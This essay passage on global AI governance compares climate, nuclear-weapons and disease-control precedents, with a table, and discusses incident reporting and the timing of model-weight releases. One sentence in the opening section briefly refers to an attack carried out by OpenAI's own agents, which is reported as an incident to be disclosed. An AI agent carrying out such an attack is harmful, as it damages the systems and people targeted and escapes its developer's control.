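Honest reporting can also harm those who do it. South Africa told the world about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. An AI developer that reports an incident could face lawsuits, new restrictions or a ban abroad. Governments could make a reporting system work better by protecting those who report promptly and by also accepting warnings from victims and outside researchers.

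Private researchers have already shown that a warning can get through despite the rivalry between the US and China. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* describes how Calif, a small Californian security company, used AI tools to simulate a major breach of WeChat, the Chinese app that more than a billion people use. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the problem. This case was easier than most because Tencent wanted to know about the flaw and Calif had nothing to hide. It would be harder for OpenAI to tell Beijing about its own agents' attack.

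Help for countries with weak defences has also arrived late when rich countries needed the same supplies. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues, much as Chesterman does, that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The response to Chernobyl supports this view, since governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. But the response to COVID-19 shows that a crisis does not guarantee rapid agreement. WHO members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, and the United States stayed out.

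### Combining the precedents

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü draw on both the nuclear and disease analogies in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Robinson had already called for binding, globally agreed rules after the Seoul summit, according to The Elders.

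Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, as CoinGeek notes. The organisation's work is another precedent, in some ways closer to AI than nuclear control is. Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have industrial uses, so its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites. AI companies would be in a similar position, although inspectors cannot count the copies of a model the way they can weigh a chemical.

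The table compares the three main precedents.

| | Climate | Nuclear weapons | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | None; warming is a side effect | Present in terrorists and hostile states | Usually none, except in a deliberate attack |
| What governments can guard | Little; fuels are everywhere | Scarce uranium and plutonium | Laboratories and samples, but not natural outbreaks |
| Number of actors | Billions of people and companies | Nine armed states; about two dozen countries with bomb material | Every country, since an outbreak can start anywhere |
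| Ease of checking | Good for fuel use, poor for farms and forests | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Good once people fall ill, unless officials hide it |
| Benefit of the activity | Energy, food and transport | Electricity and medicine; deterrence for armed states | None from disease; large from research and travel |
| Part of the AI problem it fits | Sharing the cost of safety between countries | Protecting closed models and watching large training runs | Coping with published models and reporting incidents |

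For the threat from non-state actors, nuclear control is a more useful analogy than climate policy before a model's weights are published, and disease control is more useful afterwards. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. During that time, a government could still have required tests and guarded the files as it would guard nuclear material. After publication, the useful measures resembled those used to control disease. They included warning hospitals and banks, repairing their software and helping countries that could not do this alone.
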